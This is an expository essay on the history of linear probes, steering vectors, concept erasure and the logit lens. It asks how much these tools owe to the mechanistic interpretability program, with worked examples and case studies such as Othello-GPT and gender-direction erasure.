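# Where Linear Probes, Activation Steering, Concept Erasure and the Logit Lens Came From

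## The four tools, the reverse-engineering program, and how to judge what would have happened without it

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial-intelligence research in which researchers try to work out, from the numbers inside a trained neural network, what algorithms the network computes. In its ambitious form, the work resembles reverse-engineering a compiled program. Researchers often include four simpler tools under the same name, though none of them requires knowing which algorithm the network is running. A linear probe tests whether a simple classifier can recover some property from a network's internal state. A steering vector alters that state to change the network's behavior, concept erasure removes a property from the state, and the logit lens converts the state into an early guess at the network's output.

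Fully reverse-engineering a large model is a distant goal, and one argument for pursuing it anyway is that researchers find useful tools along the way. That argument holds only for tools the pursuit did produce. If probes and steering vectors would have appeared on the same schedule without anyone looking for algorithms inside models, their usefulness is no reason to fund that search. It would also be a mistake to dismiss the program because a tool is old, since the program may have introduced that tool to thousands of people who would never otherwise have used it. The argument therefore depends on the program's counterfactual contribution, meaning the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it.

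### What the tools operate on

A neural network computes in layers. Each layer transforms a list of numbers and passes the result on, and that result is the layer's activation. Activations change with every input, whereas the weights, the numbers learned in training, stay fixed afterwards. A transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one running vector for each token. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this vector the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*.

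The stream begins as the token's embedding, $x_0$, which the model looks up in a table. Each layer then computes something from the stream and adds the result back in, so that after $\ell$ layers

$$x_\ell = x_0 + f_1 + f_2 + \dots + f_\ell,$$

where $f_i$ is whatever layer $i$ contributed. The vector keeps the same length throughout, a few hundred entries in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. At the end the model multiplies it by the output matrix, also known as the unembedding matrix, $W_U$, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. The product is a list of scores, or logits, for the next token. (A rescaling step called layer normalization complicates this slightly; Elhage and colleagues set it aside, and so do the formulas below.)

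A transformer with no layers looks up a token's embedding and multiplies it by $W_U$, so the best it can do is learn how often one token follows another. The same direct path from embedding to output exists in larger models, where it often seems to account for pairs like "Barack" followed by "Obama". Because every intermediate vector has the same shape as the final one, a researcher can apply $W_U$ to any of them.

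A linear probe is a classifier that a researcher trains on a frozen network's activations. The researcher runs the network on labeled examples, such as sentences marked as past or present tense, records the activation vector $x$ at some layer, and fits a vector $w$ and an offset $b$ so that $\sigma(w \cdot x + b)$ predicts the label, where $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. If the probe works on new sentences, then a linear rule can extract tense from the activations, but the network itself may or may not use that information.

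A steering vector $v$ has the same dimension as the stream. Adding $\alpha v$ to $x$ at a chosen layer while the model writes pushes the text toward some behavior, such as a more cheerful tone, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. One common way to compute $v$ is to average the activations over prompts that show the behavior and subtract the average over prompts that do not.

Concept erasure replaces $x$ with an edited $x'$ from which a classifier can no longer predict a chosen property, such as the gender of the person a sentence describes. A crude version finds a unit vector $u$ whose direction encodes the property and removes the component of $x$ along it: $x' = x - (u \cdot x)u$.

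The logit lens takes $x_\ell$ from the middle of the model and computes $W_U x_\ell$, skipping the remaining layers. This gives a ranking of possible next tokens at each layer, so a researcher can see how the prediction changes through the model.

None of these formulas has a term for an attention head, a neuron or any other component. Historically, though, people may have needed someone else's work on components before it occurred to them to look at the residual stream.

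### The program and its start date

The research that does study heads and neurons got its name in 2020. According to *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), a history of the term, Chris Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability", and it first appeared publicly in the Circuits thread, a series of posts that he and other OpenAI researchers published in the online journal Distill between March 2020 and April 2021. The first post aimed to explain neurons through the weights that implement them. Olah has since said that he wanted to separate this work from saliency methods, which highlight the pixels that most influenced an image classifier's decision and were then losing credibility. So the term was originally meant to contrast with saliency maps in computer vision, not with probing, which was by then common among language model researchers.

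The thread had forerunners in Olah's 2015 comparison of neural networks to functional programs and in the Distill articles on feature visualization that he and co-authors published in 2017 and 2018. Feature visualization generates images that excite a chosen neuron as strongly as possible. March 2020 is still the sensible start date because the name and a sustained attempt to explain groups of neurons through their weights first appeared together then. A 2015 start is also defensible, and the choice would determine whether a tool from 2018 came before or after the program began.

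Researchers from the thread later moved to Anthropic, an AI company, and turned from vision to language. Their December 2021 paper gave the first explicit definition of the field, comparing it to a programmer's attempt to turn a complicated binary back into readable source code. A binary contains instructions that a machine can run, but not the variable names and structure that made the program intelligible. Nelson Elhage, the paper's first author and a software engineer by background, explains on his blog that a researcher can likewise trace a model's execution step by step and inspect every weight and activation, yet still lack the higher-level algorithm and the names for its parts.

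In the 2021 work, the team studied toy transformers with at most two layers, containing only attention heads, the components that move information from one token's stream to another's. GPT-3, a large model of the period, by contrast has 96 layers and alternates attention with blocks of ordinary neurons. The team multiplied the layers out into a sum of separate paths from input token to output score and examined the paths one at a time. This gives two matrices for each head. One determines which earlier tokens the head attends to, and the other determines how an attended token affects the output.

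In the two-layer models, the team found what they named induction heads. Given "ABABA", an induction head works with a head in the previous layer to find an earlier "A" and copy the token that followed it, so the model predicts "B". The two heads form a circuit, a group of components that together carry out an identifiable computation. The team reported much less success with the blocks of ordinary neurons, which they called a major weakness of the work.

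### Four meanings of "mechanistic"

The meaning of "mechanistic" has changed since then, so whether mechanistic interpretability produced a given tool depends on which meaning you use. Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four meanings, two technical and two cultural.

In the narrow technical sense, research is mechanistic if it uncovers causal mechanisms inside the network, meaning the functions that turn one intermediate representation into another between input and output. Linear probes do not qualify, because a classifier on activations finds a correlation. The logit lens largely does not qualify either, since it shows the state of the residual stream at a given depth but not how that state arose. Steering and erasure do intervene on the network, but making a model more cheerful by adding a vector does not explain how it computes cheerfulness. Some researchers want a stricter standard, a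 complete causal pathway from input to output. That would exclude even the work on induction heads, because explaining the heads does not explain how the model recognizes "ABABA" as a repeating pattern.

In the broad technical sense, mechanistic interpretability is any research that describes a model's internals. This includes all four tools and the studies of hidden states that language researchers published from 2016 onward. But this definition makes the counterfactual silly, because a world without mechanistic interpretability would be one in which nobody had ever studied the internals of a neural network.

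Under the narrow cultural sense, work counts if it comes from a particular community. Saphra and Wiegreffe classify a paper by whether its lead authors entered the field through that community or the AI-safety circles around it, so the same method can be mechanistic or not depending on who wrote it up. They cite a 2022 guide by Neel Nanda, a leading figure in the community, which classed activation patching (replacing an activation in one run with the activation from another, to see the effect) as mechanistic. The guide classed the paper that Nanda credited with the technique, and that used it to edit models, as not mechanistic. The broad cultural sense covers all interpretability research, so asking whether a piece of that research counts becomes trivial, as it does under the broad technical sense. Usage has kept moving toward this broad sense, to the point that some people now say "ambitious"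 mechanistic interpretability when they mean the original aim.

Here, "the reverse-engineering program" means research from March 2020 on that tries to recover the algorithms a network computes, or its circuits, regardless of who did it or where they published. Judging what the program caused requires imagining the field without it, which is easier if the program is defined by its aim than by a community or a method. However, aims are harder to check than author lists, and some papers have more than one aim.

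The closest neighbor of the reverse-engineering program is top-down representation work. To study honesty, a reverse-engineering researcher would try to find which heads and neurons compute whether a statement is true, and how they pass the result along. A top-down researcher would collect activations on honest and dishonest statements, find the direction that separates the two sets, and try adding or removing it, without explaining which components produced it. The same person may do both, but the top-down work doesn't depend on the reverse-engineering, and the four tools look much more like the top-down work.

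### Existence, timing, form and uptake

"Would this tool exist without the program?" runs together several things that a program can change.

Existence is the starkest of these and probably the rarest. Timing is easier to affect and easy to undervalue, since a discovery that others would have made a year later can still be worth a lot. A reply in the LessWrong discussion *examples of highly counterfactual discoveries*, started by the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth, gives an example. If important discoveries have to arrive in sequence, one a year, and each is worth a billion dollars a year, then making next year's discovery now also moves every later one forward, and the gain is a billion dollars a year for as long as the sequence runs.

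A program can also change a tool's form. The residual stream, for example, got its name and its design from different sources. Elhage and colleagues trace the design to earlier networks from Jürgen Schmidhuber's group and to the residual networks that followed, and they do not claim novelty for their conceptual points, many of which had already appeared in other papers. They contributed a way of describing the design, as a channel through which all the layers communicate. They deserve a fair amount of credit for the form the design took, but none for its existence.

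Uptake is whether people use a method or finding. The sociologist Robert K. Merton thought people constantly overlooked it, and his *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963) disputes the assumption that making a discovery is enough for it to enter science. Often a researcher publishes a finding, nobody notices, and it becomes part of the science only after somebody else finds it again. Gregor Mendel's laws of heredity are the standard example. A program that invented nothing could still be the reason a method spread beyond one specialist literature.

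### What multiple discovery can prove

The main way to judge whether and when a technique would have been invented anyway is to look for multiple discovery, in which two or more people reach the same result independently. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of nearly 150 cases. At least six men, for example, claimed to have independently applied electricity to the railroad. Ogburn and Thomas asked, "Given the railroad and electric motors, is not the electric railroad inevitable?" (quoted in Kelly 2010). By the same reasoning, the linear probe seems inevitable, since networks have vectors as internal states and statisticians routinely fit linear classifiers to vectors.

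"All scientific discoveries are in principle multiples," Merton wrote in 1961, as quoted in the blog post *Classics in Historiography of Science*, and he counted even those made by only one person. John Hedley Brooke, in the London Review of Books, summarizes one of Merton's better arguments, that scientists worry so much about priority because they expect someone else is about to make the same discovery, and that a discovery has a single author because rivals gave up when they read the paper.

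Merton qualified his slogan by writing that discoveries are inevitable only under conditions nobody has pinned down, because historians know who succeeded but usually have no idea how many others tried and failed. If a funder cut the number of groups working on a problem to one, he noted, the solution might no longer be inevitable, at least for a while. He also didn't consider great scientists dispensable, because he thought that others would eventually rediscover what a genius found, but that it would take many of them. Similarly, a well-staffed research program might find nothing that the rest of its field wouldn't eventually find, but find it years sooner.

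Lists of simultaneous discoveries also don't show how many discoveries were made only once. Matt Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews attempts to estimate how often researchers duplicate each other's work. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 63% said that someone had beaten them to a result at least once, but only 1.2% said it had already happened on their current project. Clancy infers a rate of around 2.5% per project. Structural biologists deposit protein models in a shared databank before they publish, so economists can see when two teams have worked on the same protein. The rate there is 2.9%. If the chance that someone else publishes an idea is 2 or 3% a year, the chance that nobody does so within twenty years is between 54 and 67%.

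Important ideas are more likely to be found independently, because more people pursue them. If someone else has a 10% chance of finding an idea each year, the chance of a twenty-year gap falls to 12%. Clancy concludes that the main body of knowledge is robust but its minor branches are not, and that the fragile discoveries are those whose importance becomes clear only in retrospect. For each of the four tools, we can therefore ask how many people wanted something like it at the time. Many people clearly wanted methods for reading linguistic properties out of language models. The first BlackboxNLP workshop, devoted to analyzing such models, met in 2018 and immediately became one of the most popular workshops at natural language processing conferences.

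Wentworth asked the opposite question. He wanted discoveries that nobody else was close to making, because he thought researchers should imitate those. His candidates included Claude Shannon's information theory and Einstein's special relativity. The replies show how hard such claims are to verify. One commenter challenged the relativity example by quoting Einstein's own view that the theory was ripe for discovery in 1905. Another suggested three kinds of good evidence that a discovery was a one-off: testimony from a small community that nobody else was close, a lost result that people hail when it resurfaces, or a neglected subject that starts producing advances once someone funds it heavily. The third kind is relevant to the reverse-engineering program, which has attracted millions of dollars in grants from philanthropists worried about AI risk, but it applies less well to subjects that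 were already active.

The most important caution in the replies is that some multiples are not independent. Gunnar Nordström and David Hilbert appear to have been near-rivals to Einstein on general relativity, but a commenter in *examples of highly counterfactual discoveries* points out that both arguably came close because his ongoing work had influenced them. Without Einstein, they may not have come close. The same check applies to any two papers that present the same interpretability tool. If both teams learned to look at activations from the Circuits thread, their agreement is no evidence that the tool would have appeared without it. The agreement is strong evidence if both drew on something older, such as the arithmetic that language researchers were doing on word vectors in 2013.

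Clancy uses the Cold War as a natural experiment, because Soviet and American mathematicians worked for decades in partial isolation and one can compare what each side found. Interpretability had a milder version of the same split. Until mid-2023, Saphra and Wiegreffe report, the mechanistic community shared most of its work on blogs, forums and chat servers, and many language researchers did not know it existed. That isolation later prompted complaints that newcomers were reinventing older methods, but it also means there is a decent case that a tool appearing on both sides before 2023 was discovered independently. After that, the comparison is less useful, because the two groups read each other's work and the program's popularity had drawn in many of the people who might otherwise have served as the comparison.

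### The kinds of evidence

Six kinds of evidence bear on the four tools, and they differ in which of the program's possible effects they can detect.

| Evidence | What it can establish | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Publication dates | A tool from before March 2020 does not owe its existence to the program | No bearing on later form or uptake |
| Mathematical derivation | Whether building the tool takes any result about circuits | Circuits work may have prompted a derivation that does not use it |
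| Independent rediscovery | Existence, and roughly timing, did not hang on one group | A shared influence can pass for independence |
| Inventors' stated aims | What problem the inventors thought they were solving | Memory and the wish for credit distort accounts |
| Comparative experiments | What users would lose if they had only the simple tools, or only the circuit-derived ones | No bearing on where a tool came from |
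| Citations, communities and software | How users came to know of the tool | Authors leave out influences they have forgotten or never noticed |

What inventors wrote in the original paper, before anyone had reason to argue about credit, deserves more weight than what they recall once a tool is famous. Whenever a biography said its subject cared nothing for priority, Merton expected to find the subject fighting over it a few pages later. For example, a book about the surgeon W. S. Halsted cites Harvey Cushing, a fellow surgeon, as saying that Halsted was indifferent to priority. About twenty pages later, it prints a letter in which Halsted claims to have anticipated a rival's work on cocaine anesthesia by "about six years (or five)".

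The method for judging what would have happened without the reverse-engineering program needs a check, because it would be worthless if it made every invention look inevitable. Researchers built some tools specifically to study circuits or the units that make them up. One example is the sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned set. If the evidence suggested that these tools would also have arrived at the same time and in the same form without the program, the most likely explanation would be a flaw in the method.

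## Linear probes: what the publication dates show

Publication dates are the easiest of these kinds of evidence to check. They matter most for the linear probe, because researchers had been publishing versions of it for years before March 2020.

### How to train a probe

A researcher trains a probe on pairs of activation and label, all from one layer of a frozen network. For an activation $h$ and any number of possible labels, the classifier is

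$$\hat{y} = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b),$$

where $W$ has one row of weights for each label and $b$ has one offset for each label. The product $Wh + b$ is a list of scores, and softmax turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the total. Fitting means choosing $W$ and $b$ so that the correct labels get high probabilities. Finally, she measures accuracy on examples that she kept out of the fitting, and repeats the procedure at other layers.

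Suppose a layer's activation has only two numbers, and she wants to know whether she can read a sentence's tense from it. Two past-tense sentences give the vectors (2, 1) and (3, 0), and two present-tense sentences give (0, 2) and (1, 3). She starts with all the weights at zero, so the probe gives each label a probability of 0.5. To see how the error changes with the "past" row of $W$, she averages $(p - y)h$ over the four sentences, where $p$ is the probability the probe gives to "past" and $y$ is 1 for past-tense sentences and 0 for the others:

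$$\tfrac{1}{4}\left[-0.5\,(2,1) - 0.5\,(3,0) + 0.5\,(0,2) + 0.5\,(1,3)\right] = (-0.5,\ 0.5).$$

A step of size 2 in the opposite direction changes the "past" row to (1, −1) and the "present" row to (−1, 1), and leaves the offsets at zero. The sentence at (2, 1) now scores 1 for past and −1 for present, which gives "past" a probability of 0.88. The probe now gets all four training sentences right.

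She then tries four new sentences. The past-tense ones are at (2, 0) and (2.5, 1), and the present-tense ones are at (0, 1) and (1.5, 1). The probe gets the last one wrong, so its held-out accuracy is 75%. If the same procedure at an earlier layer gave 50%, which is what guessing gives, she would conclude that the layers in between make tense easier to read. (With a real network she would want thousands of test sentences.)

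### Reading brains and vision networks

Neuroscientists were doing something very similar in the early 2000s. James Haxby and colleagues (2001) scanned the brains of people looking at pictures of faces, cats, houses and other objects, to find out whether the brain represents a category in one specialized spot or in a pattern spread across the ventral temporal cortex, on the underside of the brain. For each category, they compared the pattern from one half of the scans with the patterns from the other half and picked the best match. This method is closely related to a linear classifier, and it usually identified the category even when they left out the places that responded most strongly to it.

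In 2005, Chou Hung, Gabriel Kreiman, Tomaso Poggio and James DiCarlo trained classifiers on recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of macaques, a late stage of the visual system. They wanted to know how quickly and in what form that area makes an object's identity available to the rest of the brain. The classifiers identified objects well above chance from 12.5 milliseconds of activity at about 100 recording sites. Also in 2005, Yukiyasu Kamitani and Frank Tong used a linear decoder on human brain scans to tell which way a striped pattern was tilted. Each point in a scan averages over many neurons that respond most strongly to different tilts, so a single point carries little information about the tilt, but a weighted sum over many points recovered it. They could also tell which of two overlapping patterns a person was attending to.

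Brain decoding has all the ingredients of a probe except the artificial network. But the researchers who later brought the method to machine learning do not seem to have taken it from neuroscience. Alain and Bengio (2016) cite no brain-decoding work in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They name as their predecessor a 2011 paper by Grégoire Montavon and colleagues, who compressed the features at each layer of small image networks to a few dimensions with a nonlinear method, then fitted a linear classifier to the result. Deeper layers needed fewer dimensions to classify well. Other vision researchers, including Jeff Donahue and colleagues in 2014, had trained classifiers on the late layers of image networks, but mainly to reuse the features on new tasks.

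Alain and Bengio wanted to know what the layers of a network are for, given that no layer can add information about the input. By the data processing inequality, if $Z$ depends on $X$ only through $Y$, then $I(X;Z) \le I(X;Y)$, where $I$ is the mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another. They compared a photograph of a lion with a printout of an image file's raw bytes. The printout contains more information, but a person could quickly recognize the lion only from the photograph. They concluded that layers put information into a form that a simple classifier can use, and a linear probe measures how usable it has become.

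They tested this on ResNet-50, an image network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. A probe on the raw input was wrong 99% of the time. After the third of the network's 16 blocks the error was 88%, after the thirteenth 51%, and after the last 31%. The decline was almost perfectly steady, although training puts direct pressure only on the final layer to be linearly readable. They also used probes to diagnose a deliberately bad design, a 128-layer network with a shortcut around its first half. The network trained successfully, but the probes showed that the bypassed half was contributing nothing. (The current text is a revision that cites work from 2017, so October 2016 dates the idea but not necessarily every result.)

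The paper proposed probing for things other than the training labels, which language researchers were already doing. It suggested asking whether there is "any information about factor ____" at some point in the model.

### Probes for language, and concept vectors

In 2015, Arne Köhn and, separately, Abhijeet Gupta and colleagues used linear classifiers to predict properties such as part of speech, gender and tense from word vectors, the lists of numbers that language systems use to represent words. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trace probing to these papers. They report that Allyson Ettinger's and Xing Shi's groups, working on language, and Alain and Bengio, working on vision, then independently extended it to the intermediate layers of deep networks.

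Ettinger, Ahmed Elgohary and Philip Resnik asked whether the vector for a whole sentence captures its meaning, including who did what to whom. They proposed building sets of sentences in which the choice of words doesn't give away the answer, so that a classifier could succeed only if the vector represented how the words combined. Their paper mostly set out the method. Shi, Inkit Padhi and Kevin Knight asked whether a neural translation system learns the grammar of the language it translates from without being taught it. They predicted features such as voice and tense from the system's internal vectors and found that it had learned a good deal of syntax but missed some finer structure.

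Yossi Adi and colleagues posted *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks* in August 2016, two months before Alain and Bengio's paper. They tested whether a classifier could recover a sentence's length, words and word order from its vector, and found that even a plain average of word vectors carried a fair amount of information about length. Earlier work had matched individual hidden units to linguistic properties, an approach similar in spirit to what the Circuits thread later did for vision. Adi and colleagues chose probes instead because, they argued, the unit-by-unit approach depended on the particular model and could not be applied to arbitrary representations.

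Been Kim, Martin Wattenberg, Fernanda Viégas and colleagues extended the probe in a 2018 paper on testing with concept activation vectors, or TCAV. They wanted an alternative to saliency maps, because a doctor or a photographer would rather hear about a concept, such as stripes, than look at highlighted pixels. A user of TCAV collects pictures that show the concept and random pictures that don't, and trains a linear classifier to separate their activations at some layer. The concept activation vector $v$ is the direction perpendicular to the boundary between the two sets. The method then asks how much the network's score for a class, say zebra, would rise if the activation $h$ moved slightly in that direction:

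$$S(h) = \nabla f_{\text{zebra}}(h) \cdot v.$$

The TCAV score is the fraction of zebra pictures for which $S$ is positive. If stripes raise the zebra score in 80 of 100 zebra pictures, the TCAV score is 0.8. Any two sets of pictures yield some vector, so the user repeats the test with random sets in place of the concept and discards a concept that does no better. Kim's group found that stripes mattered for zebras in standard image networks. They also tried the method on a model that grades diabetic eye disease from retinal photographs. It showed that the model relied on a kind of lesion that doctors did not associate with the predicted grade, which helped explain some of the model's mistakes.

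An ordinary probe tests whether a concept is readable from a model's activations. TCAV also tests whether the model's output is sensitive to that concept. It turns the probe's weights into a direction that someone might move along, which is close to a steering vector. It doesn't identify which neurons detect stripes or how they do it.

### How language researchers fixed the method

A probe can be accurate because the network has organized the information well, or because the probe learned the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang built a test to tell these apart. For part-of-speech tagging, their control task gives each word in the vocabulary a random tag from the same 45 tags and keeps it for every occurrence, so "dog" might be tagged as an adverb everywhere. Grammar doesn't help predict these tags, so a probe has to recognize each word and memorize its tag. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity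 as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

They ran this on the first layer of ELMo, a 2018 language model, using hand-annotated English text. They compared linear probes with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), small neural networks that can learn nonlinear rules.

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
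| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Linear, restricted to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The larger MLP gains a tenth of a percentage point on the real task, but it can memorize nearly all of the nonsense labels, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Dropout, the usual way to restrain such probes, helped little with tagging, while cutting the hidden layer to 10 units helped a lot.

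Selectivity also ranked ELMo's layers differently for grammar than accuracy did. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on the second layer than on the first (96.6% against 97.2%) but more selective (31.4 against 26.0), probably because word identity is easier to read in the first layer and probes rely on it. The probe also reached 96.3% accuracy on a version of ELMo whose context layers had random weights, so people who looked only at accuracy might have concluded that the trained second layer had learned almost nothing about parts of speech.

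Others disputed the fix. Tiago Pimentel and colleagues, in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), objected that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has a single tag in a control task, so the best possible model for the control is a pure memorizer, and the task does not resemble language. They preferred to treat probing as estimating mutual information. If $T$ is the tag and $R$ the representation, then

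$$I(T;R) \ge H(T) - H_q(T \mid R),$$

where $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the tag beforehand and $H_q(T \mid R)$ is the probe's average error, measured in bits. A better probe gives a tighter bound, so on this view a researcher should use the most accurate probe available and not the simplest. The data processing inequality then causes trouble, as it had for Alain and Bengio, because a network's representation of a sentence can't hold more information about its grammar than the sentence itself does. I think the linear probe survives this argument, but only as a measure of how easily something can be read. Also in 2020, Elena Voita and Ivan Titov proposed measuring ease directly, by counting the bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the representations.

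*Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a different problem with the control task. Its method, which prompts the model instead of training a separate classifier, scored 74.48% on the random tags. That score would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests ranked it the most selective. The paper attributed this conflict to the control task's mistaken assumption that the representation can't help a probe learn random labels.

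Yonatan Belinkov, one of Adi's co-authors in 2016, reviewed the method and its critics in *Probing Classifiers* (2022). The central warning is that a network may not use a property that a probe can decode. For example, a probe can read parts of speech with 96.3% accuracy from a network with random context layers, which doesn't use them at all. Belinkov recommended changing the representation and checking whether the output changes too. One way is to remove what the probe finds, which is the aim of concept erasure.

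These corrections came from people studying language, and most appeared before the reverse-engineering program published any work on transformers. The program has since adopted some of them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability for AI safety, includes control tasks and selectivity in its account of probing. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts them to modern models, using random labels to check that its probes are not merely detecting an activation's position in a chain of reasoning.

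### Othello-GPT

The best case for the program's influence on probing comes from work on the board game Othello. Two players place black and white discs on an 8×8 board, and a move flips any opposing discs that it traps in a line. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves, written as lists of squares. The model had 8 layers and a residual stream of 512 numbers. Its training data included neither the rules nor the state of the board, but its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained copy.

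To test whether the model was keeping track of the board, Li's team trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. They described probes as a standard tool and cited Alain and Bengio. Linear probes had an error of at least 20% at every layer, not much better than the 26.7% or more on an untrained network. Probes with one hidden layer got the error down to 1.7%.

Following Belinkov's advice, they then intervened on the activations, adjusting them by gradient descent until the nonlinear probe classified one square differently. They let the model continue and compared its predictions with the legal moves on the changed board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 without the intervention. The method worked even on boards that no legal game could reach, so the model was using the board state. The representation seemed to be nonlinear "in an essential way".

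Neel Nanda was suspicious of this. He writes in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* that he expected networks to represent features as directions, and that a truly nonlinear board representation would have made him more pessimistic about reverse-engineering. He started with activation patching and looked for neurons he could interpret. Some fired on every other move. One of these, neuron 1393 in layer 5, fired on odd moves when square D1 was white and E2 was black, and on even moves when the colors were reversed. The model plays both sides, and it was recording whether a disc belonged to the player about to move.

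A linear probe cannot recover color in this case. Let $s$ be 1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is, and let $r$ be 1 for a disc belonging to the player to move and −1 for an opponent's disc. The disc is black exactly when $sr = 1$. A linear probe with score $w_1 s + w_2 r + c$ would need positive scores at $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$, which add up to $2c$, and negative scores at $(1, -1)$ and $(-1, 1)$, which also add up to $2c$, so $c$ would have to be both positive and negative. A nonlinear probe can multiply $s$ by $r$, so it had probably been computing the color from these two simpler features.

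Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) tested this systematically in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. With the labels black, white and empty, linear probes reached at most 75.0% accuracy. Always guessing "empty" is right about 53% of the time, so a probe that found every empty square and guessed between black and white at random for the rest would score about 76%. With the labels mine, yours and empty, the probes reached 99.6%. To flip a disc, they added a multiple of the probe's vector to the residual stream at each layer. This left 0.10 errors on average, about as good as the 0.12 from gradient descent.

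The probe was ordinary, but the program contributed a reason to doubt the earlier result and a way to find the right labels. Nanda reports that Chris Olah predicted, before the answer was known, that the nonlinear probe was computing on top of a linear representation. Wattenberg, who had worked on both TCAV and Li's paper, thought the representation was nonlinear. One disagreement is weak evidence, but it suggests that familiarity with concept vectors did not automatically lead people to expect a linear representation.

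But the relabeling did not require circuit analysis. DeepMind's 2017 Go program, AlphaGo Zero, already took in the board as the current player's stones and the opponent's stones, and Nanda and colleagues say this encoding makes sense in hindsight because the game is symmetric. They also credit Tomáš Mikolov's 2013 work on word vectors with the idea that features are directions. Nanda got his main results in about 20 hours, using model weights that Li's team had released. I suspect someone with no interest in circuits would have found the linear board within a few years, since the puzzle was public and the fix took little work. The account of the episode comes from Nanda himself, who presents it as a vindication of reverse-engineering, though he wrote it soon after the work and describes his false starts.

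The program's more distinctive contribution came after the probe worked. Because the residual stream is a sum, a probe's reading is a sum as well:

$$w \cdot x_\ell = w \cdot x_0 + w \cdot f_1 + \dots + w \cdot f_\ell.$$

A researcher can therefore measure how much each layer, or each attention head within it, adds to the probe's reading. Nanda and colleagues used the probe this way, as an intermediate point in a circuit, to study how the model computes that a square is empty. They found that attention heads in the first layer broadcast which squares have been played, in a direction nearly opposite to the probe's "empty" direction (an average cosine similarity of −0.862).

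Othello also provides a clear example of a property that a network represents but doesn't use. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) repeated the experiment on smaller models. Linear probes could read the board state in one-layer models, but changing the represented board state along the probe's directions showed that these models did not use it to choose moves. A four-layer model with one attention head per layer did use it, much as the original eight-layer model did.

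### What the dates settle

Researchers had linear probes by October 2016 at the latest, more than three years before the first Circuits post. Dating the program from Olah's 2015 essay would put TCAV and Alain and Bengio's paper after its start, but the brain decoders and Montavon's layer-by-layer classifiers would still come first. None of the probing work from 2015 and 2016 needed a result about circuits, so the existence of linear probes did not depend on the program. The three groups that Hewitt and Liang describe as independent could not have learned from the Circuits thread because it did not exist yet, so they pass the test for shared influence that general relativity fails.

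The dates are much weaker evidence about uptake. In his Othello post, Nanda wrote that "Probing is surprisingly legit" and listed the doubts he had brought to it, so at least one leading member of the program came to probes as a skeptic. He then gave a large readership a striking example of a probe working, along with code to try it. AI companies have since considered probes for monitoring deployed models, and safety researchers now use them routinely. The publication dates don't show whether someone who trained a first probe in 2023 learned how from Hewitt and Liang or from Nanda.

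## Concept erasure and LEACE: what the derivation depends on

The dates are less conclusive for concept erasure than for linear probes. Researchers were deleting concepts from word vectors in 2016, but the best-known method, LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), appeared in June 2023, more than three years after the first Circuits post. Its inventors could therefore have drawn on the reverse-engineering program. They published a full proof, so anyone can check what the derivation uses.

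### Deleting a gender direction

In a word embedding, differences between vectors often match relations between meanings. "Man" minus "woman", for example, is close to "king" minus "queen". Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, found that the same arithmetic reproduces stereotypes. In vectors trained on Google News, "man" minus "woman" was also close to "computer programmer" minus "homemaker". They generated 150 analogies to "she" and "he" and asked ten crowd workers to judge each one. For 29 of the analogies, at least five workers chose the rating "stereotyped".

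They were concerned about fairness. If a search engine used these vectors to rank the web pages of computer science students, and two pages differed only in the names John and Mary, it would rank John's page higher because computing terms lie closer to male names.

To find the gender direction, Bolukbasi's group took ten pairs of words, such as "she" and "he" or "daughter" and "son", and subtracted one word's vector from the other's in each pair. A single direction $g$ accounted for most of the variation among the ten differences. They then subtracted the component along $g$ from the vector of each word that ought to be neutral, such as "nurse", and rescaled the result to length 1.

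A further step made every neutral word equally distant from both words of a pair, such as "grandmother" and "grandfather". Crowd workers found much less bias in the edited vectors, which still did well on standard tests of word meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues also mention a researcher named Schmidt, who had independently noticed the bias and deleted one direction for each of several gendered pairs.

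In 2019 Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg showed that these methods mostly hid the bias, leaving much of the information about gender in the vectors. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020), which Gonen and Goldberg co-wrote, replaced the hand-picked direction with directions learned from data. Its method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), trains a linear classifier to predict gender, then removes from every word vector the component along the classifier's weights, so that classifier can no longer predict gender from the vectors. A new linear classifier may still find gender in some other direction, so the procedure repeats until a new one does no better than guessing.

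Ravfogel's group tested INLP on the 150,000 most common words in a standard embedding. A linear classifier distinguished male-biased from female-biased words with 100% accuracy before INLP and 49.3% after 35 rounds. Removing ten hand-picked directions left accuracy at 80.7%, compared with 54.4% for ten learned ones. A small neural network could still recover gender with 85.0% accuracy, as the group expected, because INLP only blocks linear classifiers.

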